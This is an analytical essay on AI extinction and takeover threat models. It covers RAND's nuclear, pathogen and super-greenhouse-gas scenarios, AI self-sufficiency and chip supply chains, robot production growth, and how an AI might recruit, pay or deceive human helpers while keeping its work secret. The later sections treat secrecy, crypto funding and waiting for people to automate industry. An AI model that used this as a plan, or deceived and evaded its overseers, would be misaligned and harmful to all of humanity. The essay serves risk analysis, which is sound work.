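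titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck. An AI that hires people to work in its laboratory has to wait for them, and one that wants to do without them must first build an automated laboratory, which also takes people and probably more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that workers who only carry out instructions need not slow the research to a human pace. He thought a specialised automated laboratory might take less than a year, or a couple of years at most, for a million superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants". He added that they would probably find the work much harder if they had to keep it secret.

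An AI that commands an obedient nation has already done most of what a takeover requires. Nanotechnology might help it defeat other countries or stop depending on human workers, but it can't be how the AI came to be in charge. Kokotajlo's estimate of a few years assumes the AI has a nation's laboratories and workers, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's story has one hired assistant and a beaker.

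## Could any weapon kill everyone?

An AI that could not build nanomachines would have to attack with something more familiar. Even people who expect the worst find it hard to say what. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew much attention in September 2026, wrote on X that month that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon at RAND, had already worked through three.

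### A hypothesis to disprove

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They expected this to hold because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. They then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might kill everyone with nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. They didn't estimate probabilities. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%, but the team doubted that such figures helped policymaking.

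The method makes a writer list the steps in each attack, but its results are easy to misread. One working scenario would refute the hypothesis, but three failed ones wouldn't prove it, because an AI might use a fourth method. The word "conclusively" also sets a high bar, so a scenario with a fair chance of working wouldn't refute the hypothesis.

### Nuclear war

RAND's team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the 12,000 or so warheads that nine countries own. If each warhead flattened 100 square kilometres, which is an overestimate for most of them, the explosions would flatten less than 1% of the world's land. The death toll in the cities would be enormous, but killing everyone else would depend on fallout, cold and hunger.

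Vermeer says there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and that even an attack planned to burn as much as possible would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. But people might die out in a milder catastrophe than that one. A better reason to expect survivors is that the effects would be uneven. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, but that Australia and New Zealand would fare much better than most countries.

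An AI would also have to start the war. The RAND team considered governments giving AI a part in launch decisions, an AI deceiving leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, and an AI breaking into the control systems. According to ABC News, the team thought safeguards prevent this "at present" but that the situation could change. Weaker safeguards would make a war more likely but no deadlier, so they would raise the risk of catastrophe much more than the risk of extinction.

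### Disease and the last ten-thousandth

The team could not dismiss disease so easily. They thought engineered pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality and spread around the world quickly. But according to Vermeer, a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. With a world population of 8.3 billion, the numbers look like this:

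| Share of humanity killed | Survivors | About as many people as |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83 million | Germany |
| 99.9% | 8.3 million | New York City |
| 99.99% | 830,000 | San Francisco |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 | A small town |

To get from 830,000 people to about 4,000, an attacker would have to kill 199 of every 200 who had survived the worst pandemic in history.

A person can survive a disease by resisting it or by never catching it. Lethality measures only how often infected people die. If a disease killed everyone it infected but missed one person in a thousand, 8.3 million people would live. Once a disease is extremely lethal, making it deadlier would kill few additional people, and the number of survivors depends almost entirely on how many people never catch it.

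Survivors who never caught the disease would also be better able to rebuild than those who were resistant to it. Resistant people would be scattered at random, so a city of a million might have 100 of them, left without running water, and many villages would have none. People the disease never reached would mostly be living together, on remote islands for example, and would still have their boats and gardens.

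Vermeer considers these communities the main obstacle, because they would inevitably cut themselves off once they heard about a species-ending pandemic. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa's governor closed the territory, and nobody there died of the disease. Western Samoa, less than 100 kilometres away, let in an infected ship and lost about a fifth of its people. If a disease spread unnoticed, like the one in *AI 2027*, nobody would have time to close a harbour, but it would still have to reach people who rarely have visitors.

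Shelters protect people only if their supplies outlast the danger. A bunker with a year's food might be enough for a pandemic that ended within months, but it would help little during ten years of failed harvests. People who stayed on the surface would have to adapt by fishing, moving, or growing different crops.

If 5,000 people survived and their numbers grew by 2% a year, recovering to today's population would take about 700 years. Small groups can grow that fast in decent conditions. Fewer than 30 people settled Pitcairn Island in the Pacific in 1790, and by 1856 there were nearly 200, even though most of the men had died violently within a few years of arriving.

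The RAND team acknowledged that survivors might not last that long. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their warning that the risk of extinction could be high even if a viable population remained, because it would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on the subject, points out that some cataclysms of the distant past might wipe out humans if they happened now. But those events are very rare. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives perhaps once in 100 million years, so one is very unlikely to arrive within 700 years. A bad harvest or a feud would be a much bigger danger to a few thousand people, but these are local problems, so they would be unlikely to wipe out separate groups at the same time.

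The team concluded that they could neither show that disease was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

### Overheating the planet on purpose

Climate change came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer's team thought people could survive even if an AI accelerated ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving to the poles. But industry can also make greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team estimated that a few hundred million tons of these would make all of Earth uninhabitable. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, they called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They added that it was unclear how an AI would be instrumental in it.

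The gases would heat every island and valley, so the attacker would not have to find the survivors there. The difficulty is making enough of them. Vermeer notes that the required amount weighs less than the plastic people produce each year, but plastic is one of the largest industries in the world, and it took about 70 years to grow from two million tons a year to more than 400 million. A secret industry with one-hundredth of that output would need about 75 years to make 300 million tons.

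Making this much gas would also be hard to hide. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues used air samples to show that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, had risen by about 13,000 tons a year despite an international ban. Other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. An AI might store its gas and release it all at once, but if a stockpile of 300 million tons leaked a thousandth of its contents in a year, the leak would be more than 20 times as large as the increase Montzka's team detected. The slow growth of the industry and the risk of discovery make this route very hard for an AI in hiding, but neither would be much of an obstacle for an AI that governments had already put in charge of their chemical plants.

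### What an AI would need

According to Scientific American, the RAND team identified four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity, and concluded that it would fail if it lacked any one of them. It would have to aim at extinction. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missiles or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep running without human maintainers, because it would still have to kill the survivors after society collapsed.

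The AI's own survival doesn't seem necessary in every case. An AI that released enough greenhouse gases could shut down the next day, and the planet would go on heating. The Sociable lists only three minimum capabilities for that scenario, and survival isn't one of them. The requirement makes sense for disease, where the first attack would probably miss some people. It also assumes that the AI does the work itself. In the attack that the RAND team outlined, humans oversaw and carried out the release, as ABC News points out.

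An AI might also cause extinction without aiming at it. The team argued that none of the three scenarios could kill everyone by accident. That seems right for weapons, but it is less clear for an AI that seeks land or energy for other purposes.

### Combined attacks

The RAND team examined each threat separately but expected a capable attacker to use several together. For example, a disease might not have to kill more than 99% of people if the attacker then fired nuclear weapons at the places where survivors lived.

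If surviving one attack had nothing to do with surviving another, a disease that spared one person in 10,000, followed by a famine that killed 99% of those left, would leave only about 8,300 people. In practice, the same people would tend to live through both attacks. A remote island in the southern Pacific, for example, would be a good place to avoid both a pandemic and a nuclear war.

Attacks can also interfere with each other. A nuclear war would stop most flights and shipping, which would help distant communities stay free of disease. It would also wreck the power grids and communications that an AI might need to find those communities. If the AI launched the missiles after the pandemic instead, they would have to work after months without their crews, and the AI would have to know where the survivors were. Combining the attacks would leave fewer survivors, but the AI would have to complete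 the difficult steps of both plans, so anyone proposing this scenario has to explain how it gets the warheads as well as the pathogen.

### Machines that search for survivors

An AI could also send machines after the people it missed. If one drone could search 100 square kilometres a day, 10,000 drones could cover all the land outside Antarctica in about four and a half months. If they missed people in forests or cellars, they could search again the following year.

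The harder part is keeping 10,000 drones flying when nobody is left to run the factories. They would need charging stations on every continent, spare parts, weapons and a communications network. The infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, according to a passage from the RAND report quoted in The Sociable. A writer who relies on the drones therefore has to show that the AI's industry can keep running without human workers. If it can, survivors would have to hide for the centuries that recovery takes.

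Maas, Matteucci and Cooke have examined whether swarms of autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe, and what barriers and disincentives stand in the way. Disincentives that restrain a government might not restrain an AI, though it would still face the practical barriers. Killing everyone would also be harder than causing a global catastrophe, because the swarm would have to find every person.

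### Making Earth unlivable without a weapon

An AI that already ran most of the world's industry might kill people just by expanding. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, which is tiny compared with the roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight that Earth absorbs. An economy that used 300 times as much energy would add about 12 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface. By standard estimates of how the climate responds, this would eventually warm the world by roughly 10°C.

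People could still live near the poles at that point. But two more doublings would quadruple the extra heat, which by a crude extrapolation would mean about 40°C of warming and leave nowhere to live outdoors. If energy use doubled every eight months, as the robot economy does in *AI 2027*, the first 300-fold increase would take about five and a half years and the last two doublings 16 months. The oceans would delay much of the warming, probably by decades.

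This route requires no pathogen, missiles or wish to harm anyone, so it is a good answer to the claim that extinction has to be deliberate. But it also has large gaps. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so the extra energy would have to come from nuclear power or from sunlight collected in space, on a scale that nobody has come close to building. The warming would also make the AI's own computers harder to cool. And the AI would need control of the world's industry before any of this began, so the takeover would already have happened.

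The AI might take the farmland first. The world's cropland is about as large as the ice sheets that the robots in *AI 2027* start to cover, so filling it with solar panels would take about as long, but people would begin to starve long before all of it was covered.

### If the outcome is loss of control

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that the RAND team measured the wrong thing. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's nine million people. An AI that took control in this way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

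The argument about timing is strong because nearly all the obstacles in the RAND study come from having to kill people who are still free to hide or fight back. An AI with permanent control could take a thousand years to kill everyone, and whether people survived would depend mainly on its goals. The Observatory is also right that the team gave no reason why a superintelligence would use only three methods, but an unfamiliar weapon would still have to reach people on remote islands.

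The Dutch surrender is a poor guide to how much force a takeover would need. The bombers came with an army that had already overrun much of the country, and the 0.01% leaves out everything it took to build and supply that army. Populations also differ in how they respond. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, about 0.09% of the population, and Britain kept fighting. Nor was German control permanent, since Allied armies ended it five years later. (Humanity as a whole would have no allies to wait for.)

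Takeover wouldn't require killing the last 0.01% of humanity, because a few hundred thousand scattered survivors couldn't reverse much. The important steps come earlier. According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at several things before anyone lost control of it, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and getting into real-world systems. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), which Vermeer co-authored, reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

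Killing most people could prevent an AI takeover. If a pandemic left 800,000 survivors and the AI's power stations then failed for lack of staff, the result would be neither extinction nor AI control.

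## Could AI systems keep running without people?

An AI that killed everyone would lose the people who keep it running. Its chips need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and humans currently supply all three. If nobody went to work, most of the world's power would probably fail within days or weeks. Coal plants would run out of coal, nuclear reactors would shut down automatically once the grid became unstable, and nobody would repair the lines after a storm. Dams and solar farms might last longer. But servers would keep breaking, and eventually the AI would need new chips, along with the mines, factories and ships that chipmakers depend on.

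This is a problem for stories like *AI 2027*, in which the AI outlives humanity and spreads through the solar system.

### From quartz to a chip

In a January 2026 post, Cotra lists the main stages of chipmaking that robots would have to take over. They would mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers, etch circuits into them with lithography machines (which print patterns using light), and then build somewhere to house and power the chips. In a little more detail, the chain looks like this:

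| Site | What happens there | What else has to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Quarry | Machines dig and crush quartz | Explosives, fuel, drill bits |
| Smelter | A very hot furnace strips out the oxygen, leaving impure silicon | Coal or wood chips, carbon electrodes |
| Refinery | The silicon becomes a gas, then a much purer solid | Hydrogen, hydrogen chloride |
| Crystal works | A machine melts the silicon and slowly pulls out one large crystal | Crucibles of extremely pure quartz, argon |
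| Wafer plant | Saws slice the crystal into discs for polishing | Diamond wire, polishing chemicals |
| Chip plant | Hundreds of steps over several months build up the circuits | Lithography machines, light-sensitive chemicals, special gases |
| Packaging plant | Machines cut up the wafer and join the chips to memory | Memory chips from another plant |
| Server factory | Workers and robots mount the chips on boards | Power supplies, cables, cooling parts |
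| Data centre | Technicians install the servers and switch them on | Transformers, pumps, electricity |

That makes nine sites, usually in several countries and under different owners. Each item in the last column also has its own supply chain. For example, one of the most advanced lithography machines has more than 100,000 parts.

The purest quartz mostly goes into the crucibles used to melt silicon rather than into the chips, and much of it comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene hit the town in September 2024, mining stopped until people had restored the power and cleared the roads. An AI without people would need robots that could do the same repairs in a place where they might never have worked before.

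### What self-sufficiency means

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human suddenly dropped dead. The population includes the chips, power stations, factories and robots as well as the software. An AI clever enough to run a power station therefore doesn't count if humans still run the power stations. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition because it makes a forecast depend on what people have built.

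The word "indefinitely" sets a high standard. The AIs could grow for a while by making their software more efficient, but they would later need more chips, new sources of power and new raw materials. They might also have to cope with pollution from their factories, or with a solar storm that damaged the grid. An AI that could only keep its existing machines going for 30 years would not meet this standard, but it might use that time to learn how to do the rest.

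Cotra also notes that AIs could control the world while still depending on people for important physical work. AIs would therefore need to be self-sufficient to outlive humanity, but not necessarily to take over.

### Ten years or fifty

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

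Lee's pessimism comes partly from the slow spread of delivery robots. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship were delivering lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though Lee doesn't think they needed a major hardware breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, the need for human help and thin profits held them back.

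This example is decent evidence of how slowly a working robot spreads when the profits are small. It is weaker evidence of how quickly companies would build a robot that could do most manual jobs, because that robot would attract far more money.

### Hands, brains and repairs

Factories already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that their brains are a bigger problem than their bodies. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind human ones. A human hand has many touch sensors, and picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing because it takes exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers have no sensors that could record what a hand feels, so an AI has no such data to learn from. One reply is that robots could use different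 sensors, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

Letting a person control a robot can help test whether the robot is limited by its brain or its body. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines for surgery and undersea construction. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. So a crude hand can do skilled work when a human brain controls it, which supports Cotra. But people mostly used remote control where they couldn't go themselves, and accepted its drawbacks. The examples don't show that a robot could do every job in a chip plant at a useful speed.

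Lee's point about repairs is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades, but he doubts that anyone is close to building a humanoid robot that is as cheap, durable and easy to maintain. If an AI needs 100 million robots and each lasts five years, factories must replace 20 million a year. If each lasts one year, they must replace all 100 million annually, more than the number of cars and trucks the world makes. If each lasts a week before an elbow motor wears out, they must replace or rebuild about five billion a year. Good repair shops would reduce these numbers, but only if robots could take each other apart.

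AgiBot, the Chinese company that ships the most humanoid robots, likewise calls supply chains, quality control and long-term maintenance "entirely separate challenges" from building a prototype (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

Cheap, reliable robots might make up for poor hands. Lee himself suggests that people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

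### What the workers know

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Thousands of workers in Taiwan have tacit knowledge about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain fault, and workers in other industries have similar knowledge.

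Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this kind of work because automating it is profitable, so the AIs may already have the knowledge. She adds that more capable AIs might also work it out by reading the manuals, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error.

Lee doubts that automation would bring large gains, because chip plants have probably automated most routine tasks already and the remaining workers handle the problems that aren't routine. Collier answers that a shortage of trained people is a serious obstacle to building plants in the United States. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced AI chips, said in 2023 that it would postpone production at its first Arizona plant because it lacked skilled workers, and it sent technicians from Taiwan. The delay supports both arguments. Automating the workers' knowledge would be valuable, but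 TSMC had trouble moving that knowledge to another country even with the experts alive and willing to travel.

The order of events therefore matters a lot. An AI that had run the plants for several years would have records of thousands of faults and how it fixed them. If a pandemic killed the staff before the AI had that experience, the AI would have to rediscover much of what they knew while its existing chips wore out.

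Collier also asked about the thousands of suppliers further up the chain, where automation would be less profitable. A company might profit from training an AI to work on the most expensive machines in a chip plant, but perhaps not from training one to make the seals for the plant's valves. Cotra's forecast depends heavily on her expectation that general-purpose robots will take over such jobs, much as one language model learned to write code, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time.

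### How many people would an AI still need?

Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people. She thinks it plausible that millions of robots could one day keep a large AI population running with help from only thousands of humans. These humans might need no special skills, since an AI could direct them through cameras and earpieces, as in Clymer's story.

Lee agrees that such a society would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but thinks it would require tens of millions of people. Someone has to repair cables on telephone poles and in crawl spaces. If the AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do the 1% of the work that the robots can't.

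Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI relies on 50,000 mines, power stations and factories, and each needs one person there at all times. If four people share the shifts at each site, the AI needs 200,000 people, even if they spend most of the day waiting for something to break. Better robots would reduce their work but not their number, unless some sites could run with no one there.

Binder treats leftover human tasks as a smaller problem. If humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This is a good argument about how fast an economy can grow, but an AI trying to get rid of the workers would still need them for the remaining tasks.

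The number of people an AI needs to keep running also affects how it could take over. Cotra points out that once this number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of defectors or coerced people might be enough. An AI that needed 200,000 people in 50,000 places could still rule the world, but it couldn't kill everyone without shutting itself down.

Robots may not be the only way to replace these people. Cotra thinks superintelligent AIs might instead develop small self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological, and she finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee thinks sufficiently clever AIs would probably find some replacement, but that it might take decades. He compares the human body to a bird. Engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but they are nowhere near building a bird. This path faces the same difficulties as nanomachines, so including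 it widens the range of possible dates but doesn't make an early date easy to defend.

### Rebuilding from scrap

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks an AI could survive with far less. He imagines that everyone dies at once, leaving behind an AI that is as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann and runs on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots also build more robots from scrap. Ordinary houses contain usable chips, and data centres contain many more.

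Byrnes grants that the growing population would need a long time to make its own advanced chips, but it would have that time. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and chips may last for decades if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. The AI could also make new chips with a simpler method. Electron-beam lithography, which draws circuits with a beam of electrons, is too slow for mass production but needs much simpler machines than the latest optical methods. An AI with no customers to satisfy could fill huge warehouses with these machines.

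Critics object that robots and solar panels depend on modern industry and would soon stop working without it. One critic argued that the power would fail within two weeks, but Byrnes's solar panel isn't connected to the grid. The critic then conceded that an AI in that position could rebuild, but slowly and painfully.

Even with that concession, the salvaged chips would wear out. If 5% failed each year, half would be left after about 14 years and a tenth after 45. People took 24 years to get from the first transistor in 1947 to the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, and that processor could not have run anything like a modern AI. The AI might go much faster because it would have textbooks and working examples, which those engineers lacked, but it would also need to, since it would have fewer and fewer chips to run on.

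Robot parts would be plentiful at first. About five million robots were in use in factories at the end of 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Many industrial arms have six joints, so these robots might contain roughly 30 million reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, according to Denain and Rivière's study for the research organisation Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). Scrapping the existing robots would therefore provide enough for about a million humanoids, although many of the gears would be the wrong size.

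The scrap scenario isn't absurd, but it makes two large assumptions: that an AI as capable as von Neumann fits on a single chip, and that everyone is dead. If the weapon left even one survivor, that person could destroy two robots and a solar panel with a hammer. A small AI colony would then need enough machines to defend itself, which would again require industry.

### How long would 100 million robots take?

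Lee thinks that going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion good robots would take 10 to 20 years. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. If factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year, the total after *n* years is 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1), which passes 100 million early in the fourteenth year. If output doubles every six months instead, starting with 5,000 in the first half-year, the total reaches 100 million in just over seven years.

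The table gives the approximate number of years for other cases, ignoring robots that wear out.

| Starting output per year | Doubling time | 10 million robots | 100 million robots | 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One year | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| 10,000 | Six months | 5.5 | 7 | 9 |
| 50,000 | One year | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 50,000 | Six months | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Needing ten times as many robots adds only about three doublings. Errors in the estimated doubling time matter more, and so does the date when robots good enough to copy first exist. Lee's median of 50 years must therefore come mostly from how long he expects to wait for such a robot.

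Output of humanoid robots in 2026 is already above 10,000. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of the year and projected more than 50,000 for the full year. The firm's total for the first nine months was above 38,000, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) quotes the head of a Chinese industry body, whose first-half figure is almost twice Counterpoint's. That is a big disagreement about the market, but it is only about one doubling, or six months to a year in the table.

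A rise of nearly 300% means that shipments almost quadrupled in a year, or doubled about every six months. If that pace continued from 50,000 in 2026, there would be 100 million humanoids around the end of 2031. With yearly doubling, reaching 100 million would take until about the end of 2036, close to the date in Cotra's forecast.

Lee said in the debate that a rapid takeoff in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't amazing. He might reasonably ask what they are used for, since more than 85% of deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to the market research firm IDC (2026). The think tank MERICS reports that humanoids in Chinese factories are still "only half as efficient as humans". IDC expects shipments to pass 510,000 a year by 2030, which would mean shipments doubling about every 14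 months from now.

Robots that already do useful factory work are spreading much more slowly than humanoids. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11%. In China, which installs more than half of them, the industry expects average growth of 5–10% a year through 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). At that rate, installations would take about seven to 14 years to double. The fast growth in humanoids is evidence that companies can increase production quickly, but it doesn't yet show that customers want millions of them.

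### The pace of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If those were all humanoids, humanoid output would have to grow nearly 190-fold from the third quarter of 2026, doubling about every four months. If simpler machines count, the world was already making more than a million a month in 2025. Denain and Rivière estimate that it made 33 million wheeled robots that year, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones.

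In *AI 2027*, superintelligences convert factories about five times faster than in the Second World War. Denain and Rivière report that growth in American fighter output rose from 1.25-fold a year before that war to 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber production grew 4.65-fold a year, but synthetic rubber still took four years to become an industry, with the government paying. Humanoid robot output would have to grow roughly ninefold a year to match the scenario.

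They then imagined useful robots suddenly creating enormous demand at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. *AI 2027* has factories making 12 million a year two years earlier. Their estimate assumes ordinary human managers and leaves out robots that help build robots, so it doesn't refute the scenario, but it shows how much of the scenario's speed has to come from the superintelligences.

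Those superintelligences would need time to build or convert factories and to make the machinery for them. Tesla's Shanghai factory took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars, and Ford took eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles. Converting the Ford plant five times faster would take seven to nine weeks. That might be possible if all the new machinery were ready, but someone would have to make it first.

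The supply of reducers would be the other cause of delay. Even if robot makers got every suitable reducer in the world, current production would limit them to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Twelve million humanoids would need 24 times as many reducers. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase in production by 2030 is plausible after a surge in demand, because reducers are much easier to make than chips. Robots with more dexterous hands would need more reducers. A superintelligence might design a robot that needs fewer. If the scenario included details like this, its date would be easier to believe.

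The rest of the story's arithmetic is more plausible once production reaches a million robots a month. If output doubled every eight months from then on, factories would make around 40 million more robots by the attack in mid-2030 and 100 million by early 2031. An AI that needed 100 million would only have to postpone the attack by several months.

Binder also supports the scenario's growth rate better than the scenario's own comparison with a car plant, which left out the suppliers. His calculation includes the steel, electricity and machine tools, because it uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He found that if robots replaced all human labour and the economy reinvested everything it could, physical output could double about once a year with 2017 production methods, or in under two years allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows far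 more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and extra factories need extra workers.

The tables measure how much each industry buys, though, not what its workers know. A supplier of one essential chemical could be too small a part of an industry total to visibly change the result. Binder also assumes AI that can do any human job. He still expects total output to take several years to double for the first time, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist yet. Electricity would take about four years to double. His growth rate for a finished robot economy is close to the one in *AI 2027*, but he allows more time to build it.

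### People may build it first

These delays would seriously hinder an AI that had to build an economy in secret. They matter much less if people build that economy openly, as they do in *AI 2027*.

Companies would have a commercial reason to buy even slow robots. Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it would pay for itself in six weeks, or in 12 weeks at half a human's speed. But a robot that broke down for good after a week would lose its owner about $25,000, so Lee is right that durability comes first. Companies also wouldn't have to wait for perfect robots. *The Industrial Explosion* describes an earlier stage in which AIs direct human workers, and estimates that this alone could increase physical output tenfold within a few years.

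Governments would have military reasons as well. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead has four times its rival's output. Binder thinks a ban would fail because production would move to the next state or country, and eventually "someone would say yes". Cotra expects AI companies to automate especially quickly, because they already automate as much of their own research as they can and could buy up slower suppliers. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked.

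If she is right, a long lead time gives people years to notice what is happening, but they may spend those years building the factories. An AI with hostile goals could wait for them to finish. A sceptic who relies on the difficulty of replacing human workers would then have to explain why people would stop before the replacement was complete.

The last few jobs may not be worth automating. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and pay someone to do the rest. A mining company would save very little by automating its last caretaker's job, but an AI that depends on the mine would need to keep that person alive. In an earlier essay for Understanding AI, Lee argued that the better way to prevent a takeover may be to keep humans firmly in control of the physical world. Leaving people in a few essential jobs would be a cheap way to start, but governments might pay to automate even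 those jobs, because a factory without staff can keep working through a war or a pandemic.

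## Would people help, and would defenders stand still?

Until robots can do all the work, an AI needs people to run mines, laboratories and power stations. Scenario writers usually have the AI pay, deceive or threaten these people, without explaining why that would work. They also tend to let the AI's weapons improve for years while human defences stay much as they are today. Both assumptions are about how people would behave, so engineering alone can't settle them.

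### Followers and employees

Some sceptics point out that conquerors such as Napoleon and Genghis Khan had more than intelligence. People followed them for their presence, speeches and record of winning, which an AI would struggle to match through text or video. It could use a charismatic front man, but then it would depend on him. It could also bribe or threaten people, though few successful leaders have relied on that alone.

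More recent experiments show that text can be quite persuasive. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had people chat with an AI that argued for one of the candidates in a coming election. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the effect of a typical campaign advert. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about ten points. That is a lot for one conversation, but a person risks nothing by changing an answer on a questionnaire, and an AI planning a takeover would need some people to take real risks for it.

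Some users become strongly attached to chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. When the company withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests. An AI that needed 300 devoted helpers would have to win over only one in 4,000 of those 1.2 million people, but those helpers might be no use in a chip plant.

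Most of the physical work is the kind people do for wages, such as driving trucks for a mining company, and doesn't require the devotion Napoleon needed from soldiers he asked to die for him. Many employees already take instructions from managers they have never met. When a website called RentAHuman opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for errands, tens of thousands signed up within days, far more than there were jobs for. The point about personal presence is therefore a good objection to scenarios where an AI needs devoted followers, but a weak one where it only needs workers.

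Some people will even commit crimes for strangers they meet online. In October 2025 a British court sentenced Dylan Earl to 17 years in prison for organising an arson attack on a London warehouse. He had done it for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, after making contact over the internet. But police arrested him within weeks of the fire, which shows that such helpers can be caught quickly.

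Keeping a secret gets much harder as the workforce grows. Suppose, using invented figures, that each worker has a one in 1,000 chance per year of discovering the truth and reporting it. With 100 workers, the AI has a 90% chance of avoiding a report that year. With 5,000 workers, the chance is less than 1%. The authorities might ignore the first few reports, and an AI could tell each worker very little. Even so, a small laboratory like the ones in Clymer's story would be much easier to hide than his bases on every major continent.

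### Money and blockades

Sceptics also doubt that an AI could rely on money, because governments can freeze bank accounts. If the AI held its own territory instead, other countries could blockade it and impose sanctions. The sceptics note that Vladimir Putin runs a large country and still can't do whatever he likes.

Cryptocurrency is harder to freeze. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and two months later the company's chief executive said that less than 4% had been frozen. But if an AI needed 200,000 workers, as in the earlier example of an economy with 50,000 sites, and paid each of them $15,000 a year, it would spend $1.5 billion in six months. It would also have to buy machinery, and most companies that sell mining equipment want to know who the customer is.

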